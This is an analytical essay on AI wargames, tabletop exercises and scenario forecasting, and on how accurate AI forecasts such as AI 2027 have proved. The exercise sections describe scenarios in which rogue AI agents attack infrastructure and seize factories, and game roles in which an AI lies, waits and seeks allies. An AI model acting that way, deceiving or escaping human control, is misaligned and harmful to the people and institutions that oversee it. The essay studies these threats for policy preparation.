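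The umpire, called the facilitator, decided what happened based on his own picture of how the world works. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, a universal basic income, an AGI whose safety was in doubt, and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. The unemployment figure came from the facilitator, not from a model. In a discussion afterwards, he revealed what had been secret, and players could record their disagreements with him.

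In 2019 the designers gave the game more structure. Four teams now represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team gets only two policy actions per turn, so it must choose what to attend to. It also assigns researchers to projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances depend on others. In the first structured version, each unit of research talent gave a team one roll of the dice.

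The two systems at the top of the tree are AGI, which in this game means an agent with its own goals, and Drexler's comprehensive AI services. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call both "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes life as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds either one must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked back on almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. They relied mainly on the memories of three facilitators, who had filled in report forms for 17 of the 43 games. A fourth researcher, who hadn't run any of the games, gave each facilitator his own forms to reread. The facilitators then separately listed their answers to the study's questions, and the group sorted the answers together and found twelve recurring patterns.

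The companies usually race each other. They tell governments how much safety matters, but often neglect it themselves. China and its company act almost as one team, while American companies bargain with their government and more often deceive it. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacks the leader to stop it from finishing. The parties rarely agree on a treaty to slow down or build the AI jointly, and when the facilitator secretly asks them whether they will comply, usually at least one cheats.

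No team delayed releasing its most advanced AI because of an immediate worry about safety, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game. But some games went better because players had paused before anyone reached the top of the tree. Running the games left the facilitators more worried about a war over AI.

As the table shows, these patterns reflect both what people chose and what the rules encouraged. The right-hand column is based on the rules that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, but attributing the patterns to those rules is an inference.

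| Pattern | What players did | What the rules contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Governments react too late | Worried about disinformation while companies were automating jobs | Companies race ahead and create new problems unless governments act early |
| Rivals steal AI research | Hacked one another, often in secret | Teams have a cyber-power score, and a good roll can hand over the research |
| Several teams finish together | Pursued the same published breakthrough | The facilitator can announce a breakthrough that everyone may use |
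| American elections upset agreements | New presidents dropped the old strategy | Dice help decide an election every four years |
| Nobody delays a release | Took the risk | Teams often finish on the last turn, when there is no later turn to wait for |

The safety rule matters even more. Each team that builds the most advanced AI rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe. Suppose each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The chance of a good ending with n systems is then:

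0.8^n, or 80 percent with one system, 64 percent with two and 51 percent with three

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, by contrast, one trustworthy AI was enough to get humanity a share in the final deal. If one trustworthy AI were always enough, each additional AI would improve the chance of a good ending.

Competition is therefore dangerous under one rule and protective under the other, even if the players make the same choices. If a facilitator reports that races end badly, that result is partly due to the rule.

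Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. The players were mostly young, educated, well-off Europeans and North Americans, so the finding that China behaves responsibly reflects how such people imagine China. The game also focuses on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, although smaller companies later built many of the best systems.

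The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, partly so that the politics would still look familiar when the advanced systems arrived. They now think the pace was surprisingly accurate. That supports their technology tree, but it doesn't show whether the players behaved like real leaders.

### RAND's crisis meetings

The RAND Corporation runs shorter exercises called Day After AGI. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, usually playing senior officials who advise the US president. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor presents a crisis, then gives a second briefing in which the situation has usually worsened. RAND's Rich Girven reported in October 2025 that his team had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. He said the goal was preparedness, not prediction. RAND's page on its *Center for the Geopolitics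 of AGI* now lists the number of simulations as in the hundreds.

These are tabletop exercises, not wargames in the strict sense, because no opposing team responds to the players' moves and the second briefing is scripted. They can show what players would recommend and why, but not what would follow from those recommendations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a game in which an unidentified attacker launches a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they wanted an assertive response that would also stop China from acting in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it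 spread. They could hardly do both, so they asked for faster ways to identify an attacker and for measures that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have begun taking over factories. In every run, the players wanted to strike back but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some thought civilians should destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment the country needed. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places at the four tables, and current or former senior officials filled 7. The results therefore mainly reflect the views of policy analysts rather than those of the people who would make the decisions.

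In another scenario, China starts a $200 billion project to reach AGI within twelve months, and then an American company says it has already reached it and asks the government for support. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found over six runs that players disagreed about what AGI was and whether reaching it first would give a lasting advantage. Those who expected such an advantage recommended faster and more aggressive action, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead in return for an understanding with China.

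RAND has since published several more reports. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Players most wanted better systems for detecting outbreaks early. They also argued over whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them completely. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in the same format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played cabinet members.

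RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* combines findings from 26 games played from April 2025 to May 2026. In nearly every one, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining schemes and unemployment systems could cope. They also worried that income tax revenue would shrink just as the need for public spending rose. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed were much less worried about jobs, even with rapid AI progress. But RAND's games started with an economic crisis, so they are better evidence of what officials would lack in such a crisis than of how likely it is.

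One result recurs across different game designs. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, describes six RAND sessions in which players learned that China had an AI that was rapidly closing the security holes American spies relied on. Many wanted to sabotage the AI, or to use their remaining access before they lost it. This resembles the attacks by trailing teams in *Intelligence Rising*, although the two games have different rules and umpires. The agreement is some evidence, but both sets of players were mostly Western and already interested in AI policy, so they may share the same fears.

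### The games behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project runs its own tabletop exercise, in which players act as governments, AI companies and the AI systems themselves. The team drew on about 25 exercises and comments from more than a hundred people when it wrote *AI 2027*. Having a person play the AI matters because that player can lie, wait and look for allies, whereas in *Intelligence Rising* a dice roll determines whether a system is unsafe.

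Sessions like these can show a writer which moves come naturally to people and which plot turns they find absurd. But the finished scenario is one story, so readers can't tell whether most groups made the choices in it or only a few did. The evidence can also be circular, because players who have already read *AI 2027* may steer towards events like those in it, and the result would look like independent support for the scenario.

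### One starting position, two sets of rules

Most of these games fix how AI works and vary what people do about it. The Robot Insurgency scenario has a rogue AI in its script, so the runs can't show whether AI would go rogue. *Intelligence Rising* allows for two kinds of advanced AI, but the players choose which to build. If games that ended with AI services went better, that might be because more cautious teams had chosen services.

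Two Moonshots comes closer to a comparison, because the players brought their own hypotheses. Whether AGI gives a lasting lead is much the same question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008. The exercise couldn't settle it, but it showed that people's recommendations depend on their answer, which is a good reason to look for evidence.

To compare hypotheses properly, designers would have to assign them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a classification by E. M. Bartels, who calls games of roughly this kind "alternative conditions" games. One for AI could work like this:

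1. Give every group the same four teams, budgets, goals and opening situation.
2. Write two rulebooks that differ in a single rule. Under the tool rules, each company's research capacity stays constant. Under the feedback rules, it grows by 50 percent a turn because AI helps with the research.
3. Assign groups to rulebooks at random, and have each umpire run both versions.
4. Decide beforehand which outcomes to count, such as thefts, treaties and attacks on the leader.
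5. Play each version many times and compare the counts.

Some differences would follow from the rules alone. Suppose company A starts with 10 research points a turn and company B with 8. After five turns, A leads by 10 points under the tool rules:

5 × 10 − 5 × 8 = 10

Under the feedback rules, five turns of growth multiply each company's first-turn points by about 13.2, and A leads by about 26:

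13.2 × 10 − 13.2 × 8 ≈ 26

But B could reach A's current total in less than half a turn under the feedback rules, and would need more than a turn under the tool rules. So under the feedback rules, B is further behind in ability but closer in time. Anyone can work this out on paper, but playing the game shows which gap the trailing team cares about, and whether it reacts by working harder, bargaining or attacking.

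The number of games needed is a serious obstacle. Suppose the trailing side attacks in six of ten games under the feedback rules and in three of ten under the tool rules. Even if the rules made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about 37 percent of such experiments. If the same attack rates held over 40 games under each set of rules, the figure would drop to about 1 percent. At the average length of an *Intelligence Rising* game, those 80 games would take about 370 hours, nearly twice as much play as the study collected in four years.

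The result would estimate how likely an event is under each hypothesis, but it would still not show which hypothesis is true. These estimates can be used in Bayes' rule to update the odds. If attacks really are twice as common under the feedback rules, a real attack on a leading laboratory should double the odds of the feedback hypothesis relative to the tools hypothesis. The ratio of the two attack rates may also be more reliable than either rate. If, under both sets of rules, amateurs playing presidents attack twice as often as real presidents would, the exaggeration cancels out in the ratio.

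### What a speculative game is good for

In a comment on *Wargaming AGI Development*, a critic suggested running a large number of scenarios under different assumptions, but thought it would be incredibly hard to design them to produce useful output. Blough answered that military games mostly teach players an established model of war, and have some predictive power where that model is good. AI has no such model, so in his view an AI game would instead produce plausible, concrete situations that people could compare with whatever models they have, and would make their discussions deeper, faster and more transparent.

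An exchange elsewhere in the thread illustrates the critic's worry. A reader asked why quantum computing, which the American team had invested in without success during Blough's student wargame, would be such a threat. Blough didn't know how the designers had represented it, but he guessed at rules such as perfectly secure communications and a 25 percent better chance of breaking into everyone else's. He added that people should be able to vary assumptions like these in an AI game. But somebody still has to choose the numbers, and no past war or experiment shows how much "AI helps with research" should be worth in a game.

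Blough's best example of what games can teach is a war college teacher's exercise in which five student teams played Athens in its war with Sparta. Four teams attacked Syracuse, although they all knew the real attack had ended in disaster. They explained that Persia was threatening Athens' wheat supply from the Black Sea, and that there was plenty of wheat near Syracuse. By playing the game, they found a reason for a decision that looks foolish in hindsight.

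The critic is right about predictions, as Blough conceded, but people can check a reason outside the game, which they can't do with an outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that trailing states attack because they fear for their independence, and that a treaty guaranteeing every state's autonomy would help. Diplomats can assess that argument without accepting the game's technology tree.

### Testing a policy inside a scenario

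In 2025 the AI Futures Project gave the name "scenario scrutiny" to a simple test for policies. People who propose a policy write a story of how it would make things better, and look for the point where the story stops being plausible. This exposes proposals that sound good in general but depend on somebody acting against their interests, or on an event happening in time.

The players in Robot Insurgency did some of this without naming it. In every run they wanted the government to be able to shut down infected machines. Then some noticed that a switch operated over a network might not work if the attacker already controlled the machine, so the switch would have to be physically built in. Shutting machines down would also require the cooperation of many companies, some of them abroad. In about two hours, the idea had become a list of requirements that someone would have to meet years before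 the crisis.

Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with changes. For example, players might be able to identify the attacker quickly, or the country might already have protected its infrastructure. If players can rule out China in the first turn, they may ask for its help a week earlier. But because the exercise has only two scripted turns, it would show that the advice improved without showing that the country fared better.

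A test of this kind also assumes the scenario's hypothesis about AI. A treaty that limits large data centres may work well in a scenario where progress depends on a few huge laboratories, but do little in one where thousands of firms improve small tools. For someone unsure which hypothesis is right, a policy that works adequately in both scenarios is more useful than one that works brilliantly in only one.

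### Language models as players

If 80 games with people are too expensive, language models could play most of them. A model can take every role, and designers can run a thousand games overnight. But models don't play as people do. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to national security experts and to OpenAI's models of the time. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions, and some were more aggressive.

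When a model acted out a discussion between team members, the characters agreed far too readily. Whether the instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths also made no significant difference. This is a serious fault in a game meant to show how people with conflicting aims behave. Newer models may do better, but someone would have to repeat the comparison with experts to find out.

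Running more games doesn't remove the fault, because every run shares the same model's habits. If those habits make any two runs correlated by ρ, then n runs are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With an illustrative correlation ρ of 0.2 between runs, a thousand runs provide about as much information as five independent ones. The correlation matters less when comparing two rulebooks, because the model's habits affect both versions. But a model might ignore a rule that would frighten a human team into attacking, so designers would need at least some games with people under each rulebook before trusting the thousand model runs.

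## Does working out scenarios make forecasts more accurate?

Suppose a scenario contains twenty details and each is 90 percent likely. If they are independent, the chance that all twenty come true is only about 12 percent:

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

The conjunction problem is that each detail added to a story makes the whole less probable but can make it seem more probable. A reader who agrees with every detail can easily finish the story thinking it likely.

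Details that fit together do less damage. If every detail after the first has a 98 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 61 percent chance:

0.9 × 0.98^19 ≈ 0.61

If each detail is still 90 percent likely by itself, the expected number of correct details is 18 out of 20 in both cases. A scenario can therefore be almost certain to contain an error and still be mostly right. This is a reason not to believe the whole scenario, but its individual details can still be used.

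### Why detail feels like evidence

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul (*Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of that suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's average estimate was higher, at 0.47 percent compared with 0.14 percent, even though both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The gap was smaller for a question about American oil consumption. Forecasters gave a 30 percent drop a 0.22 percent chance, and the same drop with a dramatic rise in oil prices a 0.36 percent chance.

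Different people answered the two versions, so the result need not reflect an error of logic. The first group may not have thought of Poland, while the second group read about a plausible way that relations could break down.

But people make the same mistake even when they see both statements together. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey, was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the second. When the question paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., the share fell to 29 percent. The error was about twice as common when the details were causally linked, as scenario writers try to make them.

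Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps, and neglect outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Suppose a plan has ten steps and each works 95 percent of the time. The story in which everything works is easy to tell, and no single failure seems worth a story. Yet the plan fails 40 percent of the time:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

Scenarios with this structure include one in which a single laboratory automates its research step by step, and another in which engineers perfect scanning, then cell models, then cheap hardware.

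### Experts who imagined too many futures

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He divided them into hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes' forecasts were more accurate. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, the foxes revised their beliefs by about 59 percent of the amount Bayes' rule required, and the hedgehogs by only 19 percent.

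Tetlock's scenario exercises reversed the foxes' advantage over hedgehogs. In one exercise, specialists judged how likely Canada was to stay together or break up, worked through ways each outcome might come about, and then judged again. Each path looked more plausible when they concentrated on it, so they raised the probability of one outcome without lowering the others enough. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes then added up to more than 100 percent. The foxes were affected most, and their forecasts got worse. Hedgehogs were less affected because they tended to dismiss any scenario that didn't fit their big idea. CXO Advisory's summary of the book lists the foxes' confusion over scenarios as the danger of open-mindedness.

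Rescaling an expert's probabilities so that they add up to 100 percent corrects only some of the distortion that comes from imagining scenarios. Suppose an expert starts with 70 percent for a united Canada and 30 percent for a break-up, and ends with 80 and 50. Dividing both by the total of 130 gives 62 and 38, so the break-up has still gained eight points merely because the expert spent an afternoon imagining it. The effect is likely to be larger for someone who spends three years writing a book about ems.

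### Does a second scenario help?

People who imagine a single outcome tend to think it more likely. Before the American election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in *Multiple Explanation* (1995) that explaining a second possible outcome reduces this bias, even if the second outcome isn't the opposite of the first. That supports Hanson's plan to do a software study alongside the em study.

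Results are less encouraging when people read scenarios written by someone else. Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol (1987) gave people several scenarios to help them forecast sales, but the scenarios made the forecasts no more accurate and didn't make people less sure of them. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) found that conflicting scenarios led people to give wider ranges, although reading scenarios of any kind made them more confident in their forecasts. Both effects can occur together because people may feel that they now understand the subject, including its uncertainty. Readers of a comparison between two AI futures may well react the same way.

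Tetlock later ran a team in a large American forecasting tournament, where some forecasters were trained in scenario development and others in probabilistic reasoning. The training, which Collins describes in *Better forecasting*, took less than an hour a year. The scenario course covered drivers, assumptions, and best and worst cases. It also taught people to make the probabilities of their options add up to 100 percent, the rule Tetlock's foxes had broken. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent. I would be surprised if scenario training did as well without its lesson on adding up.

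### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a standard procedure for comparing explanations, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. His account, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process". It has eight steps:

1. List all the hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate how consistent each pair is.
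4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the inconsistencies for each hypothesis. The one with the fewest is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few critical items.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses.
8. List future observations that would change the conclusion.

Ratings usually run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), but step 5 counts only the negative ones. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) shows how this can go wrong with an example in which hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The procedure ranks B first because A's four ratings of 2 don't count. It also leaves out how likely each hypothesis was to begin with.

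To test the procedure, Mandel and colleagues gave 50 British intelligence analysts a puzzle about a captured man who belonged to one of four invented tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. The analysts knew how common each of twelve traits was in each tribe and which traits the man had, so they could calculate the right answer with Bayes' rule, provided the traits are independent. A randomly chosen half of the analysts had just learned the procedure and had to use it, while the rest could work as they liked. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the same analysts' written notes.

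| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities (random guesses: 0.33) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Took the size of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Correlation between how useful analysts thought each clue was and how useful it really was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

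The difference in average error could easily be due to chance. But the experiment gives no evidence that the procedure improves probability estimates, and the procedure probably encouraged analysts to ignore the size of the tribes. Twenty of the 25 analysts also departed from it by counting supporting evidence that they should have left out, which may have helped them.

In real intelligence work, reports are vague and sources lie, unlike in an invented puzzle with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which verbal reports of varying reliability suggested that a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The procedure again gave no advantage. People who used it also tended to treat a report that supported both hypotheses equally as evidence for whichever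 one it mentioned.

Adjusting the analysts' probabilities afterward did improve accuracy. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent, the average error fell by 35 percent. Averaging the adjusted figures over all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent. Averaging reduces the error of random numbers by a similar amount, so little of the improvement from averaging is due to the wisdom of crowds. Brief training in Bayesian reasoning also helps. Karvetski and Mandel cite an earlier experiment in which the share of analysts who consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable rose from 53 to 83 percent.

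These trials are evidence against ignoring prior probabilities and supporting evidence, as Heuer's procedure does. The Bayes' rule calculation that compared emulation with accumulated tools uses both, so it avoids those faults. However, somebody still has to choose the numbers for that calculation, whereas the tribe puzzle included them.

### Acting out a conflict

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, tested whether people can predict a decision better by acting it out. He used real conflicts whose outcomes were known but not famous, such as a nurses' pay dispute and an occupation of a gallery by artists. Some participants used a method he calls simulated interaction. Each read a description of the situation and of one role, then they met and negotiated in role, and their decision was the forecast. Other people read about the same conflicts and predicted what happened without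 role-playing.

In Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, role-playing did better than game theorists, and game theorists did better than unaided judgement. J. Scott Armstrong, who had long recommended role-playing, noted in his commentary *Assessing Game Theory* that it beat the other methods in five of the six conflicts and roughly halved the error of unaided judgement. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, extended the comparison to eight conflicts:

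| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students using unaided judgement | 357 | 32% |
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Simulated interaction | 105 | 62% |

In his thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green also tried a method in which experts list similar past conflicts and see how they ended. Its forecasts were right 45 percent of the time. Expertise made no apparent difference to accuracy, although the experts he asked had expected it to.

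Imagining the roles in a conflict improves forecasts much less than acting them out. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong asked people to put themselves in each party's position in nine conflicts and predict what it would do. Naval postgraduate students were right 31 percent of the time and undergraduates 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60 percent of the time.

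This is a problem for desk analysis, where one author imagines what everybody would do. When the AI Futures Project imagines a committee voting on whether to keep using a dangerous system, a group of players would probably predict the vote better than a writer. But Green's evidence comes from only eight or nine conflicts, however many forecasts he collected about them, and Green and Armstrong both favoured the method. His participants also faced one decision in a familiar kind of dispute, usually with a short list of possible outcomes. An AI game covers many decisions over several imaginary years, and an umpire decides what the technology can do. Role-playing may improve forecasts of what the people in such a game would do, but Green's results don't suggest that it improves forecasts of the AI.

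### Old predictions

Hanson answers general doubts about long-range forecasting by citing past successes. People who argue this way often cite a list of predictions about life a hundred years later that John Elfreth Watkins published in the *Ladies' Home Journal* in 1900. Watkins expected people to telephone China from New York and to send colour photographs over any distance. He also expected strawberries as big as apples, the extermination of flies and mosquitoes, and an alphabet without C, X or Q. Scott Alexander checked the list in his review of *The Age of Em* and judged only 8 of the 28 predictions even somewhat right.

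Whether 29 percent is good depends on how hard the predictions were, and nobody knows what a typical educated person would have scored in 1900. Selection also makes the record look better, because many people published predictions around that time and later writers remember the lists with striking hits. If a hundred forecasters each have a 5 percent chance of producing an impressive list by luck, about five will, and people will cite those lists.

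A fairer test grades a scenario whose author people were already watching before the results came in. Two by Daniel Kokotajlo come close.

### Grading *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a plausible account of 2022, then continued from it year by year to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a post on LessWrong, picked out 35 predictions for the first three years:

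| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The post's own bottom line gives 8 and 6 for the middle columns, which doesn't match its yearly figures.)

The grader also scored each prediction from 0 to 2 for correctness and reported an average of 1.43. In an earlier study that used the same scale, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov scored 0.82. Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, so the difference in scores reflects how far ahead he was looking more than his skill. Kokotajlo's accuracy also falls steadily over only three years.

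The grader wasn't one of the forecasters, which is an advantage, but spent only about an hour grading and relied mostly on intuition. Several scores also changed after Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague on *AI 2027*, saw the first version. Some of the predictions were easy, such as the one that hype would build in 2022.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had foreseen that by 2025, making models bigger would matter less than letting them work longer before answering, in groups that check one another's work. These groups, which he called "bureaucracies", look a lot like today's AI agents. He also predicted an American fight with China over chips, but dated it two years too late. He thought he had been lucky to get so many of the years right.

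Kokotajlo's worst misses concern society and factories. He expected a flood of AI propaganda, and political groups so divided that they would use separate internets. New chip factories also took longer to build than he expected. But he denies that he generally exaggerates how fast AI spreads, since he predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 and now puts the number in the billions. The grader of the 2025 post similarly noticed that specific technical claims did better than claims about society. This difference matters more than the overall score for anyone who wants to use AI scenarios to predict wages, politics or war.

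### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project said its aim for *AI 2027* was "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to grade the scenario on that. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual pace of change in each quantity with the pace in the scenario. As of February 2026, the team estimated that events overall were moving about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. It judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

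| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

In July 2026, the team raised its estimate from 65 percent to about 75 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario began in April 2025 and went from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months later. At 65 percent of that pace, these developments would come after 32 to 51 months, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 percent, they would come after 28 to 44 months, between August 2027 and the end of 2028. The team expects investment in computing to slow down, which would push both ranges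 later.

Self-grading is weak evidence, even when the graders try to be fair, because it involves many small choices. The 65 percent comes from averaging categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the team had a reason to average by category. The team also had to choose which graph to use for the time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that AI can complete with a given reliability. Progress was at 66 percent of the expected pace when measured against the graph the team originally published, and at 104 percent when measured against a version that corrected an error in it.

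The estimate of how much AI speeds up research raises a similar problem. One of the forecasters explained in a reply at Second Thoughts that the estimate scored very low mostly because the team had revised its view of the starting level, and much less because growth had been slow since then.

Outsiders have judged progress to be both faster and slower than the team did. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in the autumn of 2025, estimated that reality was about one month behind the scenario after six months, or moving at about 83 percent of its pace. In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario was much too fast. He cited OpenAI data on its own staff's use of AI. The length of real research tasks that AI could complete there with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than in *AI 2027*. Benchmarks mostly consist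 of tasks that a computer can mark, so it is quite possible that the scenario is accurate about benchmarks but inaccurate about messy work.

The scenario's financial forecasts have had mixed results too. The team expected the leading company to reach $55 billion in annualised revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion in 2026. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). The same month, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If both reports are right, revenue is ahead of the scenario and valuation is well behind.

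The team's forecasts have also changed. It lengthened its timelines during 2025, then shortened them slightly in AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). By November it had published another update, after a report by the research group METR. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz counted that update among several moves towards earlier dates and complained that the forecasters should have changed their forecasts months before.

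None of this shows whether writing the scenario helped. Kokotajlo and Lifland might have forecast just as well with a spreadsheet. The best available comparison is with people who forecast in other ways. Todd (2026) scored many of them over 18 months in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Nearly all had expected slower progress than occurred, whereas the scenario writers had expected faster progress. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

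The apparent success of scenarios may reflect who writes them. People who already expect rapid progress are the most likely to write a scenario about it, and when progress is fast, they will do well whatever method they use. Separating the effect of the method from that of the people would require randomly assigning forecasters to write scenarios or not, then scoring both groups on the same questions some years later.

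### Hanson's 30 percent

Hanson claimed less for *The Age of Em* than the AI Futures Project did for *AI 2027*. He put the book's usefulness at 30 percent if his key assumptions hold. His unconditional figure is 10 percent in one source and 5 percent in another. The difference may come from the book's revised 2018 edition, so it would help to cite the edition along with the number.

The conjunction calculation offers a rough check. Six assumptions carry most of the em scenario, from cheap copying to the weakness of other AI. If they are independent and the whole set has a one-in-three chance, which is what 10 percent implies, each has an average probability of 83 percent:

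(1/3)^(1/6) ≈ 0.83

With the 5 percent figure the average is 74 percent. These are high numbers for claims about brain science, law and economics a century ahead. They look worst for the assumption that other AI stays far below human level, because forecasters on Metaculus gave emulation only a 1 percent chance of arriving first. If we use their figure for the assumptions as a whole, the book's chance of being useful falls to 0.3 percent:

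0.30 × 0.01 = 0.003

That is too harsh, because it treats the book as worthless in every other future. Its argument about wages applies to any worker that firms can copy cheaply, whether or not that worker is a scanned brain. For the overall figure to return to 5 percent, the book would have to be a useful guide to nearly 5 percent of the futures without ems, which isn't absurd.

The 30 percent estimate is almost impossible to test. It is conditional on ems arriving, so nobody can score it if they never do, and even if they arrive, "useful guide" could mean almost anything. Hanson's later estimate of 80 percent has the same problem.

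### What scenarios are for

Most of the experiments concern only forecast accuracy, but people also write scenarios to find things that others have neglected or to pinpoint where they disagree.

Lifland accepted on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he still thinks specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones, are worth working out in detail. Kokotajlo told Collier that sometimes a future he had dismissed turns out to make sense at each step, while one he had expected turns out to have plot holes he can't fix. When he wrote about 2026, he had to decide what chatbots would say about themselves and their place in the world, and how that story would develop between chatbots and people. He said he only thought to ask this neglected question because he had reached that part of the scenario.

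Tversky and Kahneman warned about scenarios but agreed that they can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. Their Polish example illustrates this if the first group had overlooked the invasion. But one author's recollection is weak evidence, and I know of no experiment that compares how many important considerations people find with and without scenarios.

Kokotajlo also thinks that people talk past each other when they argue about "multipolar" worlds or "fast" takeoffs, and would do better to exchange stories. After an exchange somewhat like this, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* turned out to agree about the next few years much more than either side had expected.

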